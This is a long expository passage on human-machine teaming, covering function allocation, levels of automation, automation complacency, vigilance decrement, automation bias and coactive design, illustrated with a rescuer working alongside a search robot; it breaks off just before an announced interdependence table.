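# Human-Machine Teams: Interdependent Roles, Fixed Function Allocation and Complacency

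## What are the two ways of dividing work between people and machines?

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine working toward a common goal, such as a pilot and an autopilot or a rescuer and a search robot. The team's designer has to decide how its members share the work. Researchers in human factors, the field that fits machines and jobs to people, have argued over how to do this since the Second World War.

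The older way is function allocation, in which the designer divides a job into functions and assigns each one to the person or the machine. The newer way starts from interdependence, where one team member's work depends on, or can be improved by, what another does. Its advocates want people and machines to take interdependent roles and share an understanding of the task. They expect this to keep people engaged and to keep them from trusting the machine too much, but few experiments have tested this directly.

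### One building, two designs

Suppose a rescuer and a ground robot have to search an office building after an earthquake. The rescuer stands outside with a tablet. The robot, a tracked vehicle the size of a suitcase, carries a camera, a heat sensor and a laser scanner. Together they must cover four floors, find anyone still inside and report which routes a rescue crew can use. The heat sensor is good, but it misses people who lie behind thick insulation.

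A designer who allocates functions lists the tasks and divides them between the robot and the rescuer. The robot drives, maps, scans for heat and chooses the next room, while the rescuer judges whether a warm shape is a person and sends in the crew. During a search, the robot moves along a corridor, and whenever its sensor detects something warm, it sends the rescuer a picture and waits. Between pictures, the rescuer watches the screen.

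A designer who starts from interdependence can use the same robot and sensor but have the robot and the rescuer work on one map. The robot marks the rooms it has scanned and those where dust spoiled the scan. The rescuer adds information the robot's sensors can't pick up, such as a caretaker's report of two people running toward a storeroom on the third floor. The robot's route depends on these marks. At a half-blocked doorway, the rescuer steers while the robot adjusts its tracks to keep from slipping. This is a joint action, a single action that the person and the machine carry out together. When the scan of the storeroom comes back empty, the rescuer has reason to doubt it and asks for a second look with the camera.

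The storeroom example illustrates the argument for interdependence. In the allocated version, the sensor finds nothing warm in the room, so the rescuer gets no picture of it to judge. But the example is unfairly favorable to interdependence, because it relies heavily on the caretaker's tip, which a good designer could have included in the allocated version too.

### How function allocation works

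The classic tool for dividing work between people and machines is Fitts's list, which compares their abilities. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a research programme for air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, part of which appears in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at reacting quickly to control signals, exerting large forces smoothly and precisely, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, and reasoning deductively.

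Read literally, the list gives the designer a procedure, which is to break the job into functions, compare person and machine on each, automate those the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. Some of the 1951 entries are out of date (nobody would now say that people are better than machines at long-term storage of information), but this barely affects the procedure, because a designer can revise the entries and apply the same rule.

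The rule has an obvious gap because it treats each function as wholly human or wholly automatic. To fill it, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance. The levels run from full human control of a function to full machine control. Gawron (2019) restates the ten levels in *Automation in Aviation*. Here they are for one function of the search, choosing the next room.

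| Level | What happens when the team needs a next room |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rescuer chooses without help. |
| 2 | The robot lists every room it could enter. |
| 3 | The robot narrows the list to a few rooms. |
| 4 | The robot suggests one room. |
| 5 | The robot suggests one room and enters if the rescuer approves. |
| 6 | The robot announces a room and enters unless the rescuer vetoes it in time. |
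| 7 | The robot enters a room and then informs the rescuer. |
| 8 | The robot enters a room and informs the rescuer on request. |
| 9 | The robot enters a room and informs the rescuer only if its program calls for it. |
| 10 | The robot chooses and acts, and ignores the rescuer. |

Small steps on the scale can matter a great deal. If a rescuer looks away, the robot stops at level 5, but at level 6 it keeps driving because the rescuer has not objected.

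In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension. They split a task into four stages, based on how a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a machine has four levels instead of one. The search robot might have a high level for acquiring information, since it aims its own sensors, and for analysing it, since its software turns scans into a map and picks out warm shapes. Its level might be low for deciding, since the rescuer chooses rooms from a short list, and high for acting, since the robot drives itself to the room.

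The model includes a method for choosing among such profiles. The designer first considers how each would affect people's workload, skills, tendency to stop checking, and situation awareness, which means their grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The designer then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. So by 2000 function allocation had moved well beyond a two-column list, and its proponents were already considering how automation affects people.

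### Three ways for attention to fail

Those side effects need separate names, because a design can cure one and leave another alone. Over-trust is trust in a machine that exceeds what its actual performance justifies. A rescuer who believes that the heat sensor finds everybody over-trusts it. Automation complacency is a matter of conduct: checking a machine less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures are missed or caught late. The rescuer who never asks for a second look at an empty room is complacent in this sense, whatever he or she would answer on a questionnaire about trust. (The experiments on why people stop checking get their own section.)

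The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. It can occur even when people don't trust the machine. A rescuer who thinks poorly of the robot and watches its video feed closely will still tend to miss more after an hour than in the first ten minutes.

All three contribute to out-of-the-loop problems, in which people struggle to notice that automation has gone wrong and to take over from it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on the research, traces these problems to poor monitoring, vigilance and trust, to machines that give too little feedback, and to people being less engaged when the machine does more. Being in the loop means taking an active part in a task's decisions or actions.

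### The substitution argument

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue against dividing functions according to whether people or machines perform them better. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, and that it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. In their view, any method of sorting functions this way wrongly assumes that a function stays the same when a designer moves it from a person to a machine. Dekker and Woods would have designers ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

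For example, handing the driving to the robot does more than remove one task from the rescuer's list. A rescuer who steers also learns things, such as which floors tilt and where the tracks lose grip. Once the robot drives, the rescuer no longer learns these things and must also follow the robot's route, work out why it has stopped, and judge whether to step in. The designer's original list did not include this new work because it did not exist before the robot took over the driving.

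Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) build on the same argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They write that automating a subtask always creates new interdependence between the person and the machine, whether planned or not. They also borrow David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that people soon use up any slack a new technology creates by working faster or taking on more. For example, if the robot leaves the rescuer with free time, someone will give the rescuer a second robot.

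Their objections to levels of automation are more technical. They argue that the levels have no consistent order, because autonomy has at least two dimensions, self-sufficiency (how well a machine copes alone) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). A machine can score high on one and low on the other. A robot that picks its own route but gets stuck on stairs, for example, has no natural place on a single scale. They also object that the levels describe how to separate duties, while many of the hard problems concern how each team member can support the other's work. Finally, Bradshaw and colleagues complain that the levels encourage designers to treat activities as a sequence when they happen at the same time.

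Bradshaw and colleagues use the same two dimensions to define over-trust in a different sense from the usual one. They mean an error in how people deploy a machine, letting it run freely in a situation beyond its abilities. The opposite error, under-reliance, is holding back a machine that could cope, as NASA did when it micromanaged the early Mars rovers. A commander could over-trust the robot by sending it unsupervised into a smoke-filled basement, even if every rescuer on site thought it useless there. People's reported feelings about a machine are therefore not enough to show whether an organisation over-trusts it in this sense.

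Bradshaw and colleagues base their argument on cases and other people's research, and report no experiment of their own. They rely heavily on a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, told the department to abandon its debate over levels. But part of the passage they quote objects that people misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a vehicle operates at one level at a time. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* similarly responds to the complaint that the scale offers no guidance for design by pointing out that it was never meant to in the original 1978 report. Part of the criticism is therefore about uses of the levels that their inventors did not propose.

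### The replies

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had jointly developed their own levels of automation in the 1990s, answered the critics in separate papers in 2018. The National Academies committee summarizes their case in four points. Levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function. They offer a systematic way to predict how automation will affect people's awareness, workload and performance. They can change during the work. Finally, designers cannot avoid the decisions that the levels describe.

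The committee says Kaber and Endsley "refuted" the critics, which is too generous. Levels can change over time, which does answer the charge that function allocation is static. A later section covers adaptive allocation, in which functions pass back and forth between person and machine during the work. But changing the levels doesn't answer the substitution argument. If the robot and the rescuer switch who drives every ten minutes, the design still treats driving as a single task that stays the same whoever does it. The point about unavoidable decisions is true but does little to rebut the critics, who never denied that somebody has to decide who drives.

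The claim that a scale can predict awareness and workload matters more, but it assumes that automation changes the human part of the work, as Dekker and Woods had said. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had already looked at middle levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Supporters of function allocation had this goal well before anyone used involvement as an argument for interdependence.

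The committee thinks the forecasting works, within limits. It finds that more automation tends to improve performance when all goes well but to leave people in a worse position when the machine fails. Middle levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problems. These findings cover awareness, workload and task performance, not how much people said they trusted the machine.

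Jamieson and Skraaning, who run experiments in nuclear control rooms, are much less impressed. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their reply to Kaber in the same journal issue, returns to a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which had used anyone but students. It re-examines those four, from 2001 to 2009, and adds an experiment of their own in which licensed operators ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant with four levels of automated procedures. Across the five studies, more automation went with better routine performance in one and worse in another, and three showed no relation. Situation awareness showed no relation to automation in the three older studies that measured it. In the nuclear experiment it rose as automation increased, the opposite of what models based on levels of automation predict.

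Five studies is a small number, and "no relation" here means only that the differences were not statistically significant. A larger gap is that only one of the five measured how people performed when they had to take the main task back from the machine, which is the subject of the most worrying prediction drawn from the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning have good grounds for doubting that results from students transfer to control rooms, but they have not shown that trained operators escape the harm.

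They also report that several airlines based written policies on a rigid hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in ways that don't fit a single order. In support of using levels, Kaber points out that the car industry's standards body has adopted its own for automated driving.

Other replies in that 2018 issue took a range of positions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, which appeared online a year earlier, argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of the concerns about its use in design. Sheridan, whose work began the debate, was more pessimistic. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubted that a science of function allocation for system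 design was achievable and expected the design of large systems to remain a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that a fixation on teamwork or trust would narrow designers' options just as levels have.

### What is left of the dispute

Both camps accept that automation changes the human job, and both worry about people who only watch. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes that designers start with levels of automation while a system is still a concept, then bring in the rival method, coactive design, once they reach the details. Coactive design, covered in a later section, starts from the ways team members depend on each other. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) likewise treats the level of automation as one design choice among several.

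Later work makes the two approaches even harder to separate. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, reviewed research on allocation but included only papers about interdependent teamwork toward a common goal, and they classified coactive design as a function allocation framework. Van Tuijn et al. describe "team design patterns", diagrams that extend the older allocation models to show how roles, responsibilities and coordination fit together.

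The camps still disagree about where a designer should begin and what the levels can predict. On the starting point, Kaber summarizes Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, as saying that levels record who does what, but a designer also needs to know who *can* do what. In the search, "the robot scans, the rescuer judges" describes who does what. It leaves out that the rescuer could also find people in the camera picture if somebody sent it, and knowing this would have saved the people in the storeroom.

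The word "interdependence" has two meanings here. The National Academies committee counts the machines in the experiments on levels as interdependent with their operators because both worked toward common overall goals. By that standard, the allocated search is interdependent too, because the rescuer cannot judge a warm shape that the robot has not found. The advocates use a stricter definition, in which each member can notice and make up for the other's shortcomings and the design gives them the means to do it. An experiment that compares "interdependent" with "independent" work may use either meaning, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

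### The claim to test

The claim that interdependent design keeps people alert and properly sceptical combines the effects of interdependence itself, shared information and active involvement. Each could work in a different way and affect a different measurement.

Interdependence could help people catch failures. If the rescuer's next step builds on the robot's scan, a bad scan may cause visible trouble in the rescuer's own work. This could happen whether the rescuer's trust in the robot stays the same or rises. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that close interdependence, under the right conditions, leads people to treat a machine as a teammate instead of a tool and draws on social habits that evolved for cooperation among humans. Those habits may make the work go more smoothly, but they don't guarantee that people will check the machine's work carefully.

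Shared information is most directly relevant to trust calibration, the process by which trust comes to match a machine's actual performance. If a map shows where dust spoiled the scan, the rescuer can see which rooms to check again. The benefit should be that rescuers spend more effort checking the doubtful rooms and less on the rest, though their average trust might not change. But the map helps only if they are looking at it, which the National Academies committee says is true of transparency in general: it helps only once the person's attention is on the system.

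Active involvement is the ingredient most clearly linked to the vigilance decrement, because a rescuer who steers and chooses rooms spends less time waiting for rare signals. It also depends least on the theory of interdependence, because a designer can get it from the old scale by moving the choice of rooms from level 7 down to level 3. But it adds to the workload, and a rescuer busy steering through a doorway may have no attention left for the heat sensor.

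If a study introduces all three at once and the team saves more people, it shows that the combination helped the team, but not that the rescuer checked more. The robot may have searched better because it had the caretaker's tip. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need one group that gets the shared map and only watches, another that steers without the map, and a sensor that fails at times chosen in advance.

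## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

Suppose the search robot reports that a storeroom is empty when two people are lying in it, and the rescuer sends the robot on to the next room. The rescuer may have been talking to the ambulance crew and never looked at the scan. Or the rescuer may have been looking but, after an hour of blank corridors, no longer noticed much. Or the rescuer may have read "empty" and believed it, although the camera picture on the same tablet showed a shoe. These failures have different causes, though people tend to call them all complacency.

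The rescuer who was talking to the ambulance crew shows automation complacency, which usually sets in when a person's attention moves to other work. The rescuer worn down by blank corridors shows the vigilance decrement. Taking "empty" as settled is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where a person acts on the machine's wrong advice.

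### Bainbridge's argument

The argument that automation itself causes these failures predates most of the experiments. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks that nobody planned as a job.

Much of the work automation leaves to people is monitoring, and they do it badly. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

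Her deeper objection applies even to an operator who never tires. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only ask whether they look acceptable. But if the plant brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, human judgment is a poor standard to hold it to. (People who oversee AI agents face the same difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

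Automation can also hide faults. If a tank leaks, a controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet wider, so the operator sees a normal reading until the valve can open no further. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She rejected keeping operators alert by deliberately making the computer fail more often, because they would then stop trusting it.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and her half-hour limit applies to people watching a display where almost nothing happens. Pilots and plant operators often do several jobs at once, and no experiment showed how much difference that makes until ten years later.

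### The 1993 experiment

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people control simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that helped them prevent collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People responded faster to the late failure than to the early one, although they should have done worse on it if the aid's good record had made them complacent.

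Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, designed a harder test. They suspected that the earlier participants had not become complacent because the session was fairly short and they had only one task. Cockpit incident reports suggested that pilots become complacent when they are responsible for many things at once.

Their 40 participants therefore did three jobs at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a moving target by hand, managed the fuel and watched a set of gauges. A program detected and corrected malfunctions on the gauges, and the participants had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the program's reliability stayed constant through four half-hour sessions, at either 56.25% (9 of every 16 malfunctions) or 87.5% (14 of every 16). For the others, it switched between those two levels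 every ten minutes.

People working with the program whose reliability was constant detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people working with the program whose reliability varied detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When Parasuraman and colleagues repeated the test with the gauges as the only task, people detected nearly all the malfunctions, whether the program's reliability was constant or variable.

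The single-task result is the best evidence about the mechanism. When people had only the gauges to watch, they could still see the malfunctions over half an hour. They missed them when they also had two manual tasks to do and the gauges seemed not to need watching. However, the experiment measured only whether people detected failures, so the shift of attention was an inference until later researchers tracked people's eyes.

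The figures also don't quite fit the common summary that people stop checking machines that work well. According to Prinzel, participants did equally badly with the constant program at its low setting, which left them to catch seven of every 16 malfunctions and was very unlikely to have earned their confidence. He reports the conclusion that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability, but other results suggest the level matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though they still did worse than people who monitored without automation.

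One explanation for the effect of consistency comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that when people accept an impression without thinking about it, they tend to keep it for as long as each new encounter looks the same. A program that changes every ten minutes gives them a reason to think again. Ordinary learning may be enough to produce the effect. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), a simulated network of simple connected units reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of variable reliability. (It also reproduced what happens when operators get control back from time to time, which belongs to a later section.)

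Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the main comparison in 1997, this time with the gauges in the center of the screen. People still missed failures when reliability was constant, so the earlier misses were not simply due to the gauges being off to one side. Both experiments used failure rates that no airline would accept, though, since even the better program missed one malfunction in eight.

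### Rare failures and experienced controllers

A machine in everyday service may go months without failing. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one alone, or the complex one alongside other work. Among those with the simple task or with other work, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The timing made no difference for those who had only the complex task.

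The decline on the simple task looks like a vigilance decrement. Competition for attention cannot explain it, because there was no competing task. A designer who removes competing work may therefore leave the operator with a job too dull to do well.

Most of this research used volunteers with no professional experience of the task, so the objection that Jamieson and Skraaning raised about studies of automation levels could apply here too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers. The controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which they would share decisions with pilots, and had an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular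 conflict than with no aid.

Eye movements suggest why some controllers missed the automation's error. According to Merritt and colleagues' summary, those who missed it had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process than those who caught it. Where people look measures checking more directly than their detection rate does. But the finding rests on very few failures, and Bainbridge's point about written logs also applies to looking, because people can look at a number without taking it in.

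Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. They also confirmed the condition on which the 1993 result depended: complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

### Why watching gets worse with time

Psychologists have documented the vigilance decrement for more than 70 years and still disagree about its cause. The leading account, which Joel Warm developed, holds that watching is hard work that draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and that people detect less as the supply runs down. In *Attention and automation* (2002), Young and Stanton proposed nearly the opposite, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the work at hand, so an operator with almost nothing to do has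 little capacity ready when something goes wrong.

The two accounts imply different remedies. People need breaks, clearer signals and less to watch if watching drains them, but they need more to do if idleness shrinks their capacity.

Warm's account has the larger body of evidence. In a 1995 meta-analysis, he and his colleagues found that people's ability to tell signals from background falls more steeply as the task gets harder. A 2018 driving study, reported by the engineering news site Electronics360, also supports his account. Researchers from Rice University and Texas Tech University had 60 drivers sit in a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards it might miss. The drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive. They did worse when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress, which is hard to reconcile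 with the idea that they had too little to do.

Yet a 2007 drone simulation by Warm's own group fits the rival account, because the decrement disappeared when people could use the mouse to destroy the threats they spotted. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that laboratory displays contribute much to the decrement by boring people and depriving them of any sense of control. People who monitor for a living also tend to get breaks that experimental participants do not.

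A longer drone simulation, published in 2018, was designed to be more like a real job. For two hours, 131 students at the University of Central Florida each supervised four drones. Their main tasks included counting green diamonds on an aerial picture and telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, which differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Software recommended an answer each time, and the student had to confirm or change it before time ran out. The recommendations were right in 60% of cases for one group and 86.7% for the other. The experimenters kept the pace slow to make the work monotonous and therefore tiring.

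Accuracy on the tanks, the harder of the two tasks, fell as the session went on, especially with the less reliable software. That fits the depletion account. But the students also relied on the software less, confirming its recommendations on the tanks less often as time passed. One might expect tired people to rely on it more to save effort. Over-trust is therefore a poor explanation of the decline, and students probably made some of the later errors by overriding correct recommendations or letting them lapse.

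Designers would naturally give idle operators more to do, but extra tasks also made people miss failures in the 1993 experiment. A later section discusses whether returning part of the work to the operator avoids this problem. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on cognitive science and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. If so, no arrangement of tasks will make a person a dependable final safeguard.

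### When the machine's answer ends the search

Automation bias can occur even when a person is alert and can see the evidence. The standard demonstration is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with the flight instruments alone. The aid prompted its users when something needed attention, but it sometimes failed to do so and sometimes recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong. The instruments were always right, and both groups could read them.

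When the aid gave no prompt, its users missed 41% of the events. The students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed it 65% of the time. These are measures of detection and reliance, not of what anyone said about trust. The participants were students with little at stake, so the percentages probably don't carry over to an airline cockpit. But the aid's users had everything the other group had, plus the aid, and still did far worse whenever it failed. (A later section looks at whether a second crew member, or having to answer for one's decisions, makes people more careful.)

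Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found the same pattern among professionals in 2004. They tested film readers, who examine breast X-rays for signs of cancer, on a set of films that included many cancers a detection program had missed. Readers who used the program detected 21% of the cancers it left unmarked, while a comparison group without it detected 46%. The readers with the program seem to have taken a missing mark as evidence that the film was clear. The films were unusually difficult, and the set deliberately over-represented the program's mistakes, so the program could still have helped patients overall.

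In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the same effect when they gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% among the most experienced.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review combines complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. The two overlap, since a person who never looks at the instruments will make omission errors that fit either term. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, when a person reads the instrument, sees that it contradicts the aid and follows the aid anyway. More frequent checking would not prevent that error.

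People also make the opposite mistake of relying on machines too little. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids, even when the advice would help them. A design that makes people generally more suspicious of a machine can therefore reduce overreliance but lead them to ignore more good advice.

### Can it be sensible not to check?

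In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the most serious objection to the idea of complacency. Checking takes time and attention that a person could spend on something else. If a machine rarely fails, the best policy may be to check it rarely. Anyone who follows that policy will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. As quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

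Suppose that in the search, one in every 100 rooms the robot reports as empty has a person in it, and that a second look with the camera takes two minutes and always shows whether someone is there. A rescuer who checks every room reported as empty spends 200 minutes for each extra person found. Suppose also that the same rescuer finds one person every 50 minutes by following up the warm shapes the robot has already flagged. The rescuer then finds four times as many people in the same time by following up flagged shapes. As long as any remain, the rescuer should not check the rooms reported as empty, even though this will leave some people undiscovered.

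Now suppose that dust on one floor raises the robot's error rate there to one room in ten. Finding each extra person on that floor takes only 20 minutes of checking on average, so the rescuer should check those rooms before doing anything else. A rescuer who ignores them is complacent, unlike one who ignores the clean rooms, although an inquiry that counted only missed people might blame both. In general, a check is worth making when the chance of finding a failure, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

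The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, because how bad a 33% detection rate was depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this by assigning a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation of the same type. In the model, the best pattern of looking is the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. That counts against the idea that they were simply being efficient, though the result depends on the penalties the modelers chose.

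In 2008, Manzey's group in Berlin measured checking more directly. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. The experimenters knew which system information a person would need to look at to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare that with what participants opened, without waiting for the aid to fail. Participants looked at too little, and those who later followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more, though still not enough.

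This answers half of the objection. It separates checking from missed failures, so bad luck no longer counts as complacency. But the experiment measures how far people fell short of full verification, and Moray and Inagaki could reply that checking everything is not always worth the effort. People who verified less of the diagnosis may still have used their time well.

The same group's later findings suggest that people learn about a machine's faults rather narrowly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people work with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, and the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms checked the alarms more and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the diagnoses no more than the others did and were just as likely to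 follow a wrong one. One could call this good trust calibration, since the alarms were the part that had failed, but it also means that practice with one kind of failure may leave people unprepared for another.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail once. They found that failures had a particularly strong effect on how people later responded to the aid. This helps explain why a machine that almost never fails is so hard to supervise, because people rarely get the experience that would teach them to check it.

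### What people say about trust

Many studies of human-machine teams use questionnaires, which are much cheaper than eye trackers, to find out whether people trust a machine too much. The answers are only loosely related to how much people check the machine. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively, but they also point out that a heavy workload can draw people's attention away from a machine they don't trust. So if people in an experiment report less trust in a machine, it doesn't follow that they check it more.

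Prinzel describes research by John Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, which found that operators' use of manual control depended on whether they trusted the automation more than their own ability to do the task. Two operators who trust a machine equally may therefore rely on it very differently if one is more confident of doing the job by hand.

The standard questionnaire for people's tendency toward complacency dates from 1993 and is mostly about trust. One item asks whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at an ATM than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. They also asked how often respondents would check the automation in hypothetical situations with a heavy workload. The correlation between answers about monitoring and the amount of checking people said they would do had a magnitude of 0.42, which accounts for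 about 18% of the variation. The older questionnaire showed no significant relation to the amount of checking. All the checking was self-reported, and nobody in the study monitored a real machine.

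## How is a team designed around interdependence?

How well people check a machine depends partly on what its designer lets them see. A rescuer who watches the tablet closely and trusts the robot the right amount can still miss the people in the storeroom if the robot never sends a picture of it. Coactive design is a method for working out in advance what people need to see, starting from the ways team members depend on each other.

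The term "coactive design" dates from 2011. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out the full method in *Coactive Design* (2014) and described its use in a robotics competition. They wrote for engineers, and complained that research on teamwork mostly produces lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, which give developers little help in building anything.

### Required and optional dependence

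A team member's capacity for an activity is everything that member needs to do it competently alone, including knowledge, skills, and resources such as time and battery charge. A member that lacks any of these has a dependence. For example, a robot that can climb stairs but has enough charge for only two floors lacks the capacity to search a four-floor building.

Interdependence consists of the relationships that team members use to manage their dependencies. A dependence is required if the activity cannot go ahead without help. At the half-blocked doorway, the robot can't judge the gap and the rescuer can't feel the tracks slip, so neither can get the robot through alone. A dependence is optional if a member could manage alone but would do better with help. Progress reports, warnings and news of unexpected events are optional help. Johnson and colleagues suspect that skill with optional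 dependencies separates great teams from good ones, but they give no data for this.

Function allocation works fairly well for required dependencies, because if a team overlooks one, it can't finish the job and somebody notices. Optional dependencies are easier to leave out, since the team seems to work without them.

Meeting one dependence can also create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but the person now needs a way to control where it goes. A designer therefore needs to revisit the list of dependencies as each one is met.

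For help to work, one partner also has to be able to give it and the other to use it. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The music is the same, but each player in the duet also has to coordinate with the other. A robot that accepts corrections, for example, gains little from a rescuer who can't see when it needs one.

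### Observability, predictability and directability

Coactive design turns this extra work into three kinds of requirement. Observability means that team members show each other the relevant parts of their status and of what they know about the task and surroundings. The search robot does this when it marks the rooms where dust spoiled the scan. Predictability means that members act regularly enough for others to plan around them. If the robot always waits ten seconds before leaving a room, the rescuer knows how long there is to object. Directability means that members can influence each other's behavior through orders, suggestions or well-timed warnings. The rescuer does this when asking for a second look with the camera.

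All three apply in both directions. The rescuer's note about the caretaker's tip makes the rescuer's knowledge observable to the robot. The note also directs the robot, because the robot plans its route from the map.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the requirements with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but not always tell whether it could drive through one. When unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to the operator's handheld computer, and it decided for itself if no answer came in time. The picture provided observability, the answer provided directability, and the robot was predictable because the operator could expect it to ask before going on.

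The designer aims to provide just enough of each to support the chosen relationships, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. For example, a robot that sent a picture of every empty room would meet the requirement for observability but overwhelm the rescuer.

The three requirements have since been applied beyond robots. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a project report on AI tools in aviation, uses them for digital assistants. It urges designers to consider as early as possible how operators will coordinate with such tools.

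### The interdependence analysis table

Designers identify the dependencies in the team's work, choose and build ways to support them, and then examine how each change affects the rest of that work. They repeat these stages as the system develops.

The main tool for the first stage is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the task into steps, as in ordinary task analysis, and lists the capacities each step needs. The designer then considers each team member in turn as the one performing the step, with the others in support, and gives each member a color rating.

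| Color | Member who performs the step | Member who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The table below covers four steps of the building search, with ratings invented for the example. A dash means that the performer has no capacity for the step, so support would be pointless.

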